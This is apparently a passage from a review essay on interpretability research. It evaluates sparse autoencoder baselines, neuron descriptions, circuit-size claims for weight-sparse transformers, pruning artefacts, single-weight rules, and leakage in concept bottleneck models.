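For each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter language model described 100 random features and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that the scores separated trained from random weights in a one-layer transformer.

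The control helps explain how a random network can score so well. Random weights still process the same word in the same way each time, so "cat" produces a recognisable pattern in the activations. An autoencoder can turn that pattern into a feature that "the word cat" describes perfectly. In the control, "cat" enters as different numbers every time, which removes the pattern. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks activated mainly on one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

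This weakens the evidence that a high average score provides for having found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues saw more complex and abstract features in trained models than in random ones, but the average score didn't reflect the difference. The descriptions of the random networks' features weren't wrong, since a feature for "cat" is easy to describe.

The sparse transformer's lead over the dense ones still holds, because all four networks were trained and their scores still differed widely. But neurons that respond to single words could explain some of that lead, and Korznikov's only null baseline is guessing. A sparse transformer with random weights would be a better baseline. If its neurons also scored well above the trained dense model's, the rule of keeping eight neurons would explain more of the lead, and training would explain less.

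### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. The paper compares normal autoencoders with three handicapped kinds. One has a random decoder that training cannot change, one has a random encoder, and one has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

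On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the soft-frozen version scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained version scored 0.90. The soft-frozen version came close on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), which tests whether single features identify concepts such as sentiment. It matched the trained version on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), which tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about which language people speak there.

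The soft-frozen version is only partly random, though. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles, so training could still turn each feature noticeably towards something useful. More importantly, the description score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and both versions with a frozen decoder had a freely trained encoder.

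The random encoder is therefore the proper null baseline for this score, and it did much worse than the fully trained autoencoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The entirely frozen versions also did worse on causal editing, at around 0.6. The result is strong evidence that the standard measures are barely sensitive to whether the decoder has learned its directions, but weaker evidence that random features are as describable as learned ones.

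The same paper tests whether autoencoders find the right features, using artificial data whose true features were known. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each data point, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

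The autoencoders could reconstruct the data well while recovering few of the features because they found almost exclusively the most common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. An autoencoder can therefore miss more than 90% of the features and still capture much of the data. Anyone searching for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous behaviour, could easily miss it.

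The sparse transformer paper reports a similar problem in a real network. This result addresses the concern that artificial data might be unfair to autoencoders because real features occur together in patterns. The true directions in this network are the ones its own neurons add to a layer's output. A TopK autoencoder with the right number of features and the right sparsity reached an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with them. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

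*Sanity Checks* describes its findings on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It suggests that a new design should have to beat the frozen versions by a clear margin. This standard is reasonable and applies equally to the claim that features are more interpretable than neurons.

A high interpretability score is also a poor guide to which autoencoder will be useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They ranked the autoencoders by interpretability score and by how well they worked for steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening a feature. The two rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better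 for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relation disappeared when they chose the features with the largest effect on the model's next word.

### Scores without reading the description

All these tests rely on the assumption that the judge needs the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested whether a simple rule could answer correctly without it. The main test used fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, for 500 random features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

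In active passages, the software marked only the tokens where the feature reached at least 30% of its maximum in that passage. In silent passages, it marked a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens had any activation in the active passages. Silent passages therefore had more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in active passages. A rule that only counts marks got 96.9% of the answers right, averaged over the two kinds of passage, while the language models used as judges got 83.8%.

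The counting rule requires the number of marks in the silent passages. A rule that derives this number from the unlabelled passages scored 0.902 on 500 further features, while the judges scored 0.844. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them, but running a fixed version of the scoring software reproduced them exactly.

This shows that the answers were available without the description. Most of the evidence suggests that the judges didn't use this shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score from a local copy of one judge, previously 0.861, changed by only 0.001. The gap between two autoencoders whose published scores differed by 0.03 also hardly changed. Another judge did seem to respond to the position of the marks, a related cue. Chen concludes that the level of such a score is weak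 evidence about a description, but that the results don't show that published rankings are wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues mention no marks in their test of the sparse transformer, and without marks this shortcut isn't available. Chen's other control, which gives the judge a different unit's description to see whether the score collapses, would still be useful there. In Chen's simulation test on freshly cut text, the correlation fell from 0.331 with the right description to 0.013 with a shuffled one, so that judge was clearly using the descriptions.

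### Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Researchers have always argued for studying features partly by arguing against studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues questioned that argument in Goodfire's November 2026 study, the technical companion to its essay on image networks. They examined a current model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model and so sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks. They had software agents experiment on the neurons and write a description of each, then tested the descriptions in three ways.

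In the detection test, a judge predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage and was right 95% of the time. If the neuron was active in half the passages, that is 0.90 after the correction for chance. But the passages where it was inactive were random text, which makes the test easier. If a neuron responds only to baseball scores, the description "sport" will separate its passages from random ones quite well, though adding passages about football would show that the description is too broad.

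The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and measured how much of the damage they could undo by putting back activations that a judge had predicted from the neuron's description. They recovered 73% of the maximum possible. Unlike ordinary scores, this result is evidence of how the neuron contributes to the model's predictions. The test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this limit by showing that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3% of its range.

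In the last test, a model used a neuron's description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do with a description that merely fits the examples it came from. However, it doesn't show that the description covers everything that activates the neuron.

Tigges and colleagues also compare neurons with random directions when they analyse what neurons do in circuits. Their method sorts each neuron's activity into a few "modes", groups of cases in which the neuron plays the same part. They find that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. A flexible enough method might find a few tidy groups in any direction, so the strength of this finding depends on how much neurons outperform random directions. The description tests need the same comparison, since an agent that keeps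 trying may be able to write a usable description of almost anything.

They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions, but other results suggest that how common this looks depends on where researchers look. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made the word "John" more likely, but an automatic description of when it was active did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Scores based only on when a neuron is active may therefore have overstated how often neurons combine unrelated concepts.

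### Neurons against learned features

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some earlier comparisons also measured neurons in the wrong place. A layer multiplies its neurons' activations by weights and adds the results into a shared output, so each number in the output mixes many neurons. The earlier comparisons treated these mixed numbers as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had to choose between singular and plural verbs. This reduced the number of units needed to reproduce the model's choice by a factor of about 100, and better estimates of each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's choice.

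Neurons therefore match features on how few units a task needs, but this does not measure how easily someone can describe each unit. The results in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* are also mixed. Keeping only the strongest neurons preserved the model's predictions better than using a transcoder's features, but reproduced the layer's output less exactly. Neurons identified broad concepts at least as well as learned features did, but were worse at identifying fine-grained ones, such as particular pairs of words. Neither kind of unit is better on every measure, so the result favouring features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is best read as a result about activation patterns in one model.

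Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model too. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer's active experts, or 7.8%, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same increase in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which is dense, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore look cleaner by share but harder to read by number, because explaining one prediction requires going through every neuron needed for it.

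A more basic objection, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that Goodfire's conclusions depend on which prompts and documents it used. Researchers want to understand models partly to foresee bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary documents may fail there. testingthewaters proposes tests on nonsense text, strange tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

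The text generated from Goodfire's descriptions is a partial answer, since it activated neurons more strongly than anything in the collection. But because it was based on the descriptions, it was unlikely to reveal triggers they had missed. A better check would be to run the existing detection test on the kinds of text the post lists and score sparse autoencoder features on the same passages. Unusual text might lower both scores, and it could lower the features' scores more, because an autoencoder learns its features from text its makers chose, while the neurons come from the model's own training.

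## Circuit size in weight-sparse and dense transformers

To explain how a model produces an answer, we need to know how its neurons work together, not just when each one is active. This is hard to trace in an ordinary, or dense, transformer because each neuron connects to thousands of other components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI with almost all of these connections missing, and tested whether simple tasks need smaller circuits in them than in dense models. The sparse transformer in the previous section limited how many neurons could be active at once, whereas these models mainly limit how many weights can be nonzero.

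### Training, pruning and the 16-fold difference

After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They lowered the share they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. The models learned to predict Python code. The comparison with a dense model then went like this:

1. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue some code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote, depending on how the string began. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.
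2. For each task, a pruning program learned which nodes to keep. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a channel through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.
3. The program froze all the other nodes at their average activation over the training data, and searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task. This loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
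4. The researchers counted the circuit's edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect its nodes, and averaged over the tasks.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. Gao and colleagues retuned the pruning program for every combination of model and task, so they searched the dense model as thoroughly as the sparse one. Few comparisons of this kind match both the models' performance and the effort spent examining them.

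The ratio depends partly on the decision to count edges. Nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so 20 channels that feed 20 neurons have 400 edges. A sparse circuit that also has 40 nodes might have 25 edges, 16 times fewer. Edges are still worth counting, because each is a connection that someone would have to explain.

The researchers also found that, with the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions.

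### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task when everything else is ablated. The pruning program searches for circuits that pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence that the model normally uses that circuit for the task. A circuit is necessary if the model fails without it. When Gao and colleagues removed each circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the loss on the task rose sharply, even though each circuit was only a tiny fraction of the nodes.

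Removing any set of parts may damage a network, so the necessity test needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed random parts of the same number and type, and defined

necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

If the full model is 90% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 80% without the random parts and to 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5.

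Even a necessary circuit may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five dense models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (each layer's group of neurons), removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The gap was 5.4 points with a different method of finding circuits. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific but varied between examples. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits.

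Gao's nodes are as small as single neurons, so the result for whole blocks may not apply to them. But it would be easy to strengthen Gao's test by removing random nodes as a control and checking how removing each circuit affects the other 19 tasks.

### Closing quotes and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues also worked out three circuits by hand. The one that closes strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching quote. The circuit's main components have only 41 edges in the whole network, including those nine. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could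 have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

The bracket circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its signal over all the tokens so far. A later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes two lists. One bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, so it closes one. But if a nested list is 40 tokens long, its two brackets average only 0.05, and the model should wrongly treat it as a single list.

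The researchers confirmed this prediction on the full, unpruned model, which failed on long nested lists. They also made the model close two lists instead of one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. These tests are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the researchers used what they learned from the circuit to predict new mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so studying the sparse model revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

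The diagram of the bracket circuit is simpler than the circuit itself. The six channels in the explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. They chose the three circuits because these looked simple, and spent about a working day on each, so these circuits don't show how hard a typical one would be to understand.

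Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. In circuits for harder tasks, some nodes still serve several functions, and how strongly a node activates can carry information that a description of when it activates would miss. They also say that freezing nodes at their average activations is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Jacob Drori reported a replication with small models trained on simple English stories. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study published in Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2026, cites the result as a warning against judging circuits only by their size and task loss.

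Drori used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Drori measured size in nodes instead of edges, and the sparse models still had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The size advantage therefore mostly held up with different data and a different way of counting.

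Drori then used the pruning program to look for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of more than 95%. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the real behaviour was easier to isolate. But the full model is unlikely to have learned the nonsense rule, so a small circuit with a low loss can't by itself show that the full model works the way the circuit does.

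Even circuits for real tasks did not always work as the full model did. One node responded negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the full one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally attends back to the name instead spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes hardly responded to anything except names.

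In the most practical test, Drori pruned the model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged him", where the two people have different genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun by matching Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Rita's. These rules disagree if Peter replaces Rita, because the second then gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of the mixed-gender sentences and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule.

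Drori ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability in same-gender sentences, so they had used the wrong rule. Including such sentences during pruning would probably have prevented this mistake, but researchers can't always anticipate which wrong rules to exclude.

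Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but draws no conclusion about whether training sparse models is worthwhile. Unlike the original experiment, Drori set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The failures are therefore a serious reason to doubt Gao's circuits, but not direct evidence against them.

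### How removing parts can produce a misleading circuit

Pruning can produce a misleading circuit because the removed parts may cancel each other out. Suppose three parts of a model affect the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Part A adds 3, part B subtracts 3 and part C adds 2, so the lead is 2. If a pruning program removes A and B together, the lead is still 2, and C looks like the whole circuit. But A and B both affect the model's output, and removing only A lowers the lead to −1, which makes the model give the wrong answer.

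A pruning program can also create behaviour that the full model lacks. Many nodes might each make "is" slightly more or less likely after male names, with effects that cancel out in the full model. If the program keeps the nodes that make "is" more likely and removes those that make it less likely, the remaining circuit follows the nonsense rule. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000, so some may work by accident. Earlier work had found that selecting parts of image networks with random weights could make them perform well.

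Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations to a common size, can also make a small circuit look better than it is. Suppose a circuit adds 0.5 in the direction that favours "she", and the activations have an overall size of 10. After rescaling, the contribution is 0.05. If pruning removes most of the other contributions and the overall size falls to 1, the same contribution is 0.5 after rescaling, which is ten times as large.

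Drori tested this by making the pruned model use the full model's scaling factors. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On same-gender sentences, the circuits did better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one. Fixing the scale therefore removes one way to get a misleading circuit, but it doesn't ensure that the circuit is faithful.

Gao and colleagues anticipated some of these problems. They argued that average activations can put a model in an unnatural state, but that this should hurt performance much more often than help it. The argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance but weaker for one found by search, because pruning selects for the rare combinations that help.

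### Causal scrubbing and adversarial ablation

One stricter test is causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the test has two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two activations of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them should not affect performance. For example, any two activations that both mean "double quote" should be interchangeable.
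- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, it should be possible to replace the node's activation with any value it takes on ordinary text.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully pass. Some come close to meeting the first requirement, but in early experiments the second was much harder to meet than the test with averages. An average is a single value, so it may hide variation that would disrupt the circuit. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is a step in the right direction but may be too strict.

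Researchers can also vary which parts they remove and how much of each. If parts are unimportant for an input, removing any of them, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses random partial removals. In the example with parts A, B and C, removing half of A alone reduces the lead from 2 to 0.5, which is enough to show that A matters.

Random removals may miss a rare combination that breaks the circuit. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead search for the removals that do the most damage. They use these adversarial ablations to train a method that splits a small language model's weights into simpler pieces. Their standard for faithfulness is that any set of pieces that includes all the important ones should reproduce the model's output. If the search can use different removals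 for every input, it may break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Researchers can prevent this by requiring the same removals for a whole batch of inputs.

Drori suggests changing the pruning program to find faithful circuits, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller ones than dense models. This would be the most useful follow-up to the 16-fold result. Circuits would probably grow in both kinds of model, and it is hard to predict in which they would grow more.

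### Descriptions of single weights

Another way to compare the models is to ask what each weight does, without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for MLP weights in four models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short piece of code.

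To test a rule f, the researchers compared four losses. CE₀ is the loss of the normal model, and CE∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, so removing it costs ΔCE = CE∅ − CE₀. CE_f is the loss when they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and CE_¬f is the loss when they restore it only where the rule does not apply. They then calculated

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀)/ΔCE

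A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would score perfectly without explaining anything. A rule that applied to a random half of the text would score about 0.5.

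For one weight in Gao's model, the best rule for predicting where the weight matters was that the current word is "import" or "from". Removing the weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words undid nearly all of that increase, for a recovery of 1. Restoring it everywhere else undid almost none of the increase, for an inverse of 0. The rule therefore identified almost exactly where the weight mattered.

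The method picks the best of many rules, so some rules will fit their original text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the chosen rule on new text. For the strictest rate, called "robust," they used ten further samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
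| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These rates are shares of the nonzero weights. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. The highest and lowest rates come from models that differ in much more than sparsity, since Gao's training data was Python code and Pythia's was a broad collection of text.

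A weight in a dense model also tends to have less effect, which makes its score noisier. This could explain part of the difference, but the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with similar effects. The models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the rates varied by up to 30 percentage points.

The percentages understate how few weights sparsity leaves unexplained, and they don't show how many weights in each model have a robust rule. Suppose Drori's two models each had 10,000 weights. With 98% of its weights at zero, the sparse model would have 200 nonzero weights, of which about 19 would have a robust rule and 181 would be unexplained. The dense model would have many more weights with a robust rule, about 150, but 9,850 would be unexplained.

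Most of the nonzero weights lack a robust rule even in the best model. Some may need a richer kind of rule. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 using only the current token and 0.83 using the previous eight as well. Rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. The test removes one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that compensate for each other.

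This test avoids the main problem with pruning because the model keeps all its other weights and the rule has to work on new text. It therefore provides fairly independent support for the claim that sparse models are easier to understand piece by piece.

An Anthropic study of interference weights by Turner, Wu and Batson helps explain why dense models do worse. They calculated the direct connections between words and other meaningful parts of a one-layer dense transformer. The strongest connection from the word fragment "IN" favoured "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually outweighed this connection, so it did little harm, but it would have misled anyone reading the weights directly. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect reduced performance only slightly, but tens of millions of helpful connections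 remained, more than the model's original number of weights. At least in this form, then, the dense model was more than a simple sparse model with added noise.

### How analysis choices change a circuit

Comparing circuit sizes also requires a reliable way to find the circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much a circuit depends on defensible research choices, such as how to remove parts of the model and how to measure the result. The study used GPT-2 small, a dense model, on a task in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

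A fixed program described each circuit in a simple statement of its size and where in the model most of it lay. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers (41.1%), and the second most common described a small circuit in the late layers (28.5%). A researcher could therefore reach the opposite conclusion without making an obvious mistake.

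Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only their location, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits contained some information about the model, but the typical pair shared only 4% of their combined edges. Mahale tested one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

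Li and Subramani found a similar problem across several models. The circuits their two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits one of those methods found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so in that comparison, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

The size of a dense circuit is just as sensitive. Arora and colleagues found that measuring neurons at a better point in the layer made circuits about 100 times smaller, a much larger factor than Gao and colleagues' 16. Gao and colleagues already measured neurons at that better point, so they did not handicap the dense model in this way. Still, a ratio of 16 is small enough that an improved method could change it considerably, especially if the method helps one kind of model more than the other.

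Mahale's experiment would also be a useful way to compare sparse and dense models. If reasonable choices led to the same circuit more often in a sparse model, that would be a clear advantage for explaining the model, whatever the size of the circuits.

### What remains of the claim

Gao's experiment shows that, at a similar pretraining loss, far fewer connections are enough for simple tasks in a sparse model than in a dense one. Drori's replication makes this more credible, although the size of the advantage varies with the task. Gao's experiment does not show that the full model uses each of those circuits. There is good evidence that it uses the bracket circuit, because predictions based on that circuit held in the full model, but the other circuits need the same kind of test. The results on single weights make it likely that small sparse models are easier to understand, but no single number,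 including 16, measures how much easier.

Researchers may not need to train sparse models to get this benefit. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximated each weight matrix in the dense GPT-2 small as the product of two sparse ones. After some further training, the resulting model had the same number of active weights as a model trained to be sparse from the start, and almost the same loss (3.44 against 3.45). It needed less than 1% as much training text, not counting the text used to train GPT-2 itself.

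Yan and colleagues' sparse and dense models needed circuits of similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuits had almost no effect or improved its performance, so those circuits failed the necessity test. These results are weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' models, because only about 68% of the weights in Yan's sparse model were zero, and Yan and colleagues ranked parts by their estimated effects instead of learning which to keep. Gao and colleagues had found that such rankings give much larger circuits than their pruning method does.

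A more serious limit is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips are built to multiply dense matrices, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never match the abilities of the best dense ones. They also had difficulty scaling sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

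They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. If this works for more complex behaviour, a sparse model could be useful without replacing the dense one, but researchers would also have to show that the translation is faithful.

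## Concept bottleneck models and the meaning of their labels

People choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck model before training, whereas they have to work out what each part of a sparse transformer represents afterwards. To build a bottleneck model, they list concepts, such as "red wings" or "bone spur", and train the network to score each one and base its answer on those scores. Anyone who understands the concepts can then see the reasons for a prediction, provided that each score measures the concept it is named after.

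### Exact contributions

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary image networks into models of this kind by resizing one layer to hold one number per concept and training those numbers to match human labels. Everything after that layer uses only these scores. One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts that radiologists assess. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

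The bird model's last step is linear, so each concept's share of the result is a simple product. Suppose the total for "cardinal" is

3 × (red wings) + 2 × (crest) − 1 × (long beak)

and the network scores a photograph at 0.9 for red wings, 0.8 for a crest and 0.1 for a long beak. The total is 2.7 + 1.6 − 0.1 = 4.2, and red wings contributed exactly 2.7 of it. Setting the red-wings score to zero must lower the total to 1.5, because the image has no other route to the output. The x-ray model is less simple. A small neural network combines its ten concepts, so their effects can depend on each other, but a radiologist can still change a score and see the new grade.

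These models lost little accuracy. The best bird model got 19.9% of species wrong, against 17.5% for a standard network, and the best x-ray model was slightly more accurate than the standard one. Koh and colleagues also compared how easily someone could find the concepts in each kind of network. Linear probes fitted to the standard bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong. This is a fair comparison between two classes of model on the same data. It shows, perhaps unsurprisingly, that named concepts are easier to find in a network trained to contain them.

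### Leakage

The calculation for the cardinal is correct whatever the red-wings score measures. Suppose the network gives red wings 0.9 when the bird is at a garden feeder and 0.7 when it is in a wood, because the cardinals in the training photographs were often at feeders. The score's contribution is then 2.7 at the feeder and 2.1 in the wood. Both figures are correct, but the difference between them comes from the background, which the name "red wings" doesn't cover.

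Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, studied leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves. In their clearest example, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer for both concepts is always no and can't help with the task. A network that sees only the two concept scores should be right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

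The scores help because they express degrees of confidence. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a network might give the 9 a score of 0.03 and the 0 a score of 0.001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the next network can use the difference between them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main way in which the images varied, and that this variation alone distinguished odd from even digits 86% of the time. They had finished training the concept network before they introduced the odd-or-even task, so leakage can occur even when training does not reward it.

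*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

which means that the predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does. In the digit example, the true concepts carry none. An accuracy of 69% implies that the two scores together carry at least 0.11 of the one bit needed to settle whether a digit is odd or even.

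Training both steps together encourages leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Mahinpei and colleagues made artificial data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least two are true, and gave the model labels for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the answer; when they differ, yes and no are equally likely. The best possible AUC from those two concepts alone is therefore 0.875 (AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, counting ties as half). The trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third concept.

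When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed node for the missing concept, the node did not reliably learn that concept, and the named scores still carried information about each other's concepts. They also tried a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and they could predict each concept from the parts of the network assigned to the others.

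### Testing what a score encodes

A direct test is to correct a concept by hand and watch the output. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the model's wrong concept scores with true values, accuracy rose well above that of a standard network, so the output does respond usefully to the concepts. But the test doesn't rule out leakage, and in a leaky model a correction can make predictions worse. In the three-concept example, replacing both scores with their true values would remove the hidden information and limit the AUC to at most 0.875.

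Koh and colleagues add that nobody can change one concept in isolation if the network also has a side channel from the image to the output. They also note that correcting "swelling" may improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, so the test concerns causes inside the model. Models that link their concepts by a causal graph make a stronger claim.

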